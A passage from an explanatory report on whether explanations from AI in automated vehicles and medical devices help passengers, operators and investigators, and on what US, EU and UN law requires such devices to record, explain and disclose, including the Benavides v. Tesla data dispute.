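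However, a person was secretly standing in for the automated driver, a common technique in such research. The experiment therefore tested how passengers respond to a display but could not test whether they would notice a false explanation of the car's own decisions.

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when explanations expose mistakes. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people rode in a driverless car that explained its actions aloud. Some explanations were too vague to reveal any perception errors. Others named specific objects and so revealed errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus. Anxiety rose when specific explanations revealed errors, but people felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that revealed very few errors.

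This anxiety does little for a passenger who can't take control, but it may be necessary for someone who can intervene. In the CW-Net tests, the display gave the safety driver good reason to be more cautious around cyclists. The same explanation could therefore be judged a failure for passengers and a success for a safety driver. Rieger and colleagues (2025), cited by Berger and colleagues, also report that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task.

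A designer could reduce needless worry by telling passengers only about errors that affect the car's movement. Mistaking a van for a bus rarely changes what the car should do, but detecting a vehicle on an empty road does.

### Does the explanation arrive in time?

People generally want an explanation before an automated car acts. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises several experiments in which people preferred explanations just before an action, or only in risky situations. Lionel Robert, a University of Michigan researcher, says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations build trust only if they come before the action. But *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations in automated vehicles have not always increased trust, and *When2Talk*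 (2026) lists perceived risk, correctness, culture and driving difficulty as other influences on people's reactions.

These results concern what people like and trust. It is harder for an explanation to prevent an accident, because the person has to hear the reason, check it against the road, decide that the car is wrong, and act. In the simulator that Koo and colleagues used, the alert came about one second before the braking. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes roughly two seconds to say, so the car would probably have started braking before the driver heard the reason.

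A typical takeover experiment allows more time. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the simulated car alerted the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have crashed. That is long enough to give a short reason, but the experiment varied the traffic and the driver's other activities, not the explanation. The scenario also depended on the car detecting its own limit. At the asphalt patch, the shuttle made a false detection with high confidence and braked 0.3 seconds later. No operator could have read a message in time to stop the braking, so a message could help only with the next decision, whether to release the shuttle or hold it.

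None of these driving experiments shows that an explanation reached an operator early enough to prevent a harmful action. The CW-Net experiment comes closest, but its display changed how fast the safety driver let the car go on later runs and did not prompt the driver to intervene to prevent harm during a run. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also observe that when to explain has been studied less systematically than who needs an explanation, why, and what kind.

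A convincing test would give one group of operators an alert and another group the same alert with a reason. The system would have to be right in some scenes and wrong in others. If it were always wrong, an explanation that led people to interrupt every manoeuvre would look helpful. The researchers would count both the accidents prevented and the needless interventions. It might be better to start with slower decisions, such as a ship's change of course, than with emergency braking.

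Time pressure also makes the known remedies for over-reliance harder to use. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that explanations can make hurried operators stick to the AI's view of a problem, and reports that people rely on wrong advice less if they first form their own judgement. A driver with seven seconds hardly has time to do that. The shuttle's remote operator could do it if the display showed the live video for a few seconds before giving the software's reason.

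### Engineers and investigators

Researchers have studied engineers much less than drivers or clinicians, and technical knowledge does not seem to keep engineers from misunderstanding explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular explanation tools to examine a model trained on US census data. The tools sometimes helped them notice missing values. More often, the participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not say what a chart showed.

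They remained confident even when the researchers had altered the output so that the explanations made no sense, and some participants invented stories to explain the oddities. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. Many admitted they did not understand the mathematics but were still willing to use the charts in deciding whether to release a model. An engineer looking at a meaningless heatmap of the shuttle's camera image might likewise invent a reason why the kerb mattered.

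Engineers have an advantage over drivers because they have time to test an explanation. An engineer who suspects that the kerb affected a decision can edit it out of the image and replay the decision. The Microsoft experiment didn't test whether engineers who receive an explanation find faults faster than those who have only the decision record and a replay tool. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that logs of explanations could help developers improve perception software, but they tested passengers.

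There is even less evidence on whether explanations help accident investigators. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the investigators had a data log, but no comparison team worked without it, and the device gave no explanation of its own. In a better trial, several teams could receive the same accident record, and half of them could also receive a generated explanation. Some of the explanations would have to be false, because an investigator who accepts a plausible but wrong cause may stop looking for the real one.

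## What must a device record and explain by law, and who can obtain it?

Accident investigators can study only what a device saved, and a company may save little unless the law requires more. A legal duty to log means a device must keep data about events. A duty to inform means a company must tell users how the device works in general and where it fails. A duty to explain entitles someone to the reasons for a particular decision. Lawmakers have created many duties to log and inform, but very few to explain.

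### Recorders in ordinary cars

The oldest of these rules cover the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. In the US, Part 563 of the federal transport regulations sets out what a recorder in a car or light truck must store, though manufacturers can choose whether to fit one. The recorder must store 15 items, including speed, throttle, brake use, the driver's seat belt, the change in speed during the crash and the moment the front airbags fired. It must record speed, throttle and brake use twice a second for the last five seconds before the crash. NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 that increases this to ten times a second for 20 seconds.

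The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which the EU uses to define their contents, requires manufacturers to record an item only if the vehicle already has a sensor or system that supplies it. A UN working group is revising these rules. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the group chose ten readings a second instead of two in March 2026, although manufacturers objected to the burden. At the shuttle's speed of 36 km/h, that means one reading every metre rather than every five metres.

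None of the compulsory US items describes what the software detected or why it acted. Both sets of rules also require recording only when the speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or safety equipment such as an airbag fires. In the stop that broke the passenger's wrist, the shuttle slowed from 36 km/h to zero in two seconds, which is 2.7 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so a recorder built to the legal minimum would have saved no data about it.

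### Who was in control

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver watching the road. The European Commission intends it to apply to such cars on a compulsory basis. It adds a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, which must make an entry whenever:

- the automated system switches on or off, including whether the driver used a button, the steering wheel or a pedal
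- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system detects a collision, or the event data recorder triggers
- the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver has not responded
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Each entry gives the type of event, the date, the time to the nearest second and, where appropriate, a reason. The reason is only a category, such as "planned event", "driver not available" or "system failure". These entries can establish whether a person or the software was driving, which matters a great deal for liability. They don't include the object list, the planner's scores or any images.

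If the shuttle had been a car with this recorder, the log might show an emergency manoeuvre that started at 08:41:07 and ended two seconds later, and it would show the same if a real vehicle had been standing there.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules, too, require a data storage system, but they are not yet in force. The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to two different treaties.

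One version is UN Regulation 185, which applies to members of a 1958 agreement who accept each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) reports that a UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027.

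The other version is for members of a 1998 agreement, which include the US, Canada and China. It does not automatically become law in any of them. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, but can decline if it explains why in writing.

Regulation 185 covers buses as well as cars, so it could apply to the shuttle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

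Its recording rules go well beyond those in Regulation 157. A guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists timed events such as activation, fallback responses and departures from the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. When a trigger such as a collision occurs, the vehicle must also record detailed motion and sensor data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction proposed in April that would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The working group had agreed in February on how to define "detected objects" for the recorder.

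An investigator with both the images and the detected objects could discover the shuttle's error, but not why the network made it or what other trajectories the planner considered. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, by the British transport research company TRL, lists the questions this recorder should help to answer about an automated driving system (ADS) as "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", neither of which covers why the system chose that response.

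The recorder must also be triggered to keep any images. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for vehicles such as buses and lorries. They prefer a detected collision, possibly combined with the restraint system or a new trigger. Their concern is reasonable, because buses brake hard fairly often and each recording takes up storage. But a recorder triggered only by a collision would keep no images of a hard stop like the shuttle's. The working group has begun to discuss near misses for a later phase.

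In October 2026, Japan raised a more basic problem with the end-to-end systems in some new vehicles, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warns in its paper that people can see little of how such a model decides and that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, which makes it hard to find the root cause of an accident. Such a model may not even produce an object list to record. Japan proposes that the UN group identify the issues, then consider special requirements, before amending the rules. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so a UN duty to explain a driving decision is at least some years away.

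### American rules for automated vehicles

California requires more raw data than Regulation 157. Its Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to have a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. These data could support a replay, but the requirement covers only collisions.

At the federal level, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA has asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with fewer requirements and a stronger focus on critical safety information. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may cover data capture. Comments are open until July 2027. The regulator learns of a crash through these reports, but the company still writes them, as the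 Cruise case showed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains all three kinds of duty. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, an organisation that uses it. The articles below apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk:

| Article | Kind of duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Log | Provider | A system that automatically records events relevant to risks and to monitoring its operation |
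| 13 | Inform | Provider | Instructions that help the deployer interpret the output, including accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Inform and allow control | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Log and supervise | Deployer | Trained people to oversee the system, and logs kept for at least six months |
| 86 | Explain | Deployer | A clear account of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

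Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves open most of what a log must contain. It lists exact fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The maker of a diagnostic device could therefore probably comply with a log of times, inputs, outputs and errors, without activations or heatmaps. Article 13 requires instructions to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", which doesn't oblige the provider to build that ability in.

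Article 86 comes closest to a right to the reasons for a decision, but it is narrow. The person must have been subject to a decision that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also rest on a system from a particular list in the Act, Annex III, and most AI inside physical products is not on that list:

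| System | Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Yes |
| AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic | Yes | No |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | Yes | No, unless Annex III also lists its use |
| AI in a car or an aircraft | Not directly | No |

The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own EU safety laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it has to take Articles 12 to 14 into account, but not Articles 26 and 86. The shuttle's passenger therefore has no right under the Act to learn why the shuttle braked. A patient whom an AI wrongly ranked as not urgent could ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital might answer that the AI gave a low rating and a nurse accepted it. Article 86 sets no test of whether such an explanation accurately reflects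 how the model produced the rating.

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of a product or serve as its safety component. National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery as examples of these products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

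### Medical devices

Medical-device law already makes manufacturers collect evidence of harm. In the US, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to notify the FDA, the medical regulator, after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. It also requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documents for at least ten years after selling the last unit.

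Manufacturers must also give users instructions that cover what the device is for, how to use it and what risks remain. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA encourages makers of AI devices to describe how the model works and how well it performs for different groups of patients.

Neither system imposes a general duty to save the data behind each output or to explain an output to the patient. An adverse-event report might record that an AI missed a tumour, but the hospital might no longer have the exact image or software version needed to find out why. Article 12 of the AI Act should improve logging in Europe from August 2028.

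US law gives developers of some clinical software an incentive to make its advice explainable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so is exempt from the FDA's device rules, if it is meant to let them review the basis of its advice independently. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads chest X-rays, like the one Jabbour and colleagues tested, would remain a device however well it explained its results.

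### An investigation that depended on the manufacturer

A legal duty to record data is of limited use if only the manufacturer can read the data. The NTSB encountered this problem after a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver assistance drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

Because the investigators could not interview the driver, they relied heavily on the car's data. The data showed that Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had allowed it.

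The car had no event data recorder of the kind that Part 563 describes, and no law required one. It stored data in a control unit, but nobody sold a tool that could read them, so Tesla had to use its own software to convert the data into usable figures for the investigators. The NTSB could compare some of the results with physical evidence from the crash, but it could not decode the files independently. It recommended that the US government define what data a vehicle with automated controls should record, and that manufacturers make those data readily available in a standard format.

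Part 563 partly solves this problem for ordinary event data recorders by requiring the manufacturer to ensure that, within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale, people can buy a tool to read the data. The rule doesn't cover the much larger files that driver-assistance software produces, which were disputed in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site that cites the news site Electrek.

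The Washington Post described the dispute over the data in August 2025. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" with video and other data from its sensors and software. After that, the car's own copy was no longer accessible in the normal way. The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's family, asked for the data, but Tesla said for years that it did not have them.

The plaintiffs then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The files also showed that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla, which later found it on its own servers. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not intended to hide anything.

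Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. An ordinary event data recorder stores pedal position. The plaintiffs used the snapshot to argue that the software had detected hazards ahead and had not warned McGee in time. No regulation required the car to save what its software had detected, so if it had saved only the legally required items, the jury would have had good evidence about the driver but much less about the car.

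In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to roughly $172 million. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

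The newer UN rules might not have settled the argument over data, because they apply to automated driving and Autopilot in that car was driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) treats driver assistance separately because the driver remains responsible. The working group on event data recorders is discussing entries that would show more reliably whether a driver-assistance system was active.

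### Who can ask for the data

In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. The Act covers only event data recorders, so it did not give McGee ownership of the snapshot on Tesla's servers. It also gives an injured pedestrian no direct right to any data, so that person usually has to sue and then demand the evidence, as Angulo did.

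EU law on event data recorders gives national authorities access for accident research and analysis, with the data in anonymous form. Other laws help individuals, but each covers only part of what the shuttle's passenger would want:

- Data protection law lets the passenger ask for personal data, such as cabin video in which they appear. The company normally has one month to reply. The shuttle's object list is unlikely to count as the passenger's personal data.
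- The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the owner or renter of a connected product obtain data from its use. A passenger is neither. The Act also excludes much of what a company derives from raw data with complex software, which may include explanations.
- Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a car with automated driving functions to let third parties have the control log if they need it for a legal claim after an accident. This gives an injured person a direct route, but to a log of who was in control.

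Standard formats make these rights more useful. IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) reports that UN guidance from 2025 recommends giving authorised bodies the data promptly, in a standard machine-readable format. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes similar provisions for the new rules on automated driving. The data must be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, whether the company stores them in the vehicle or elsewhere. In a vehicle with manual controls, the display must also show when the automated system was on or off. If a retrieval rule like this had covered the snapshot in the Benavides case, the plaintiffs might not have needed a hacker, although a company can still deny that it holds a file.

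A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds and to present it in an easily understandable way. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This may be the closest EU law comes to giving someone injured by a vehicle a right to an explanation, though they have to sue to use it.

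### How long the data last

The time limits in these laws do not match:

| Law | Time limit |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Until newer entries overwrite the old ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Logs kept for at least six months |
| German Road Traffic Act | Control log deleted after six months, or three years if there was an accident |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data kept for three years after a collision |
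| EU Product Liability Directive | Three years to sue, from when the person knew of the damage, the defect and who was liable |

A patient could discover a year after a scan that an AI had missed a tumour. The patient would still have time to sue, but the hospital might lawfully have deleted the log after six months if it had judged that an appropriate retention period, and a court could not then order its disclosure.

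The shuttle's passenger has even less time, since the images may be gone within 30 seconds. A written request to preserve the data could still save the object list and the planner's scores, if the operating company chose to store them and hasn't deleted them by the time the request arrives.
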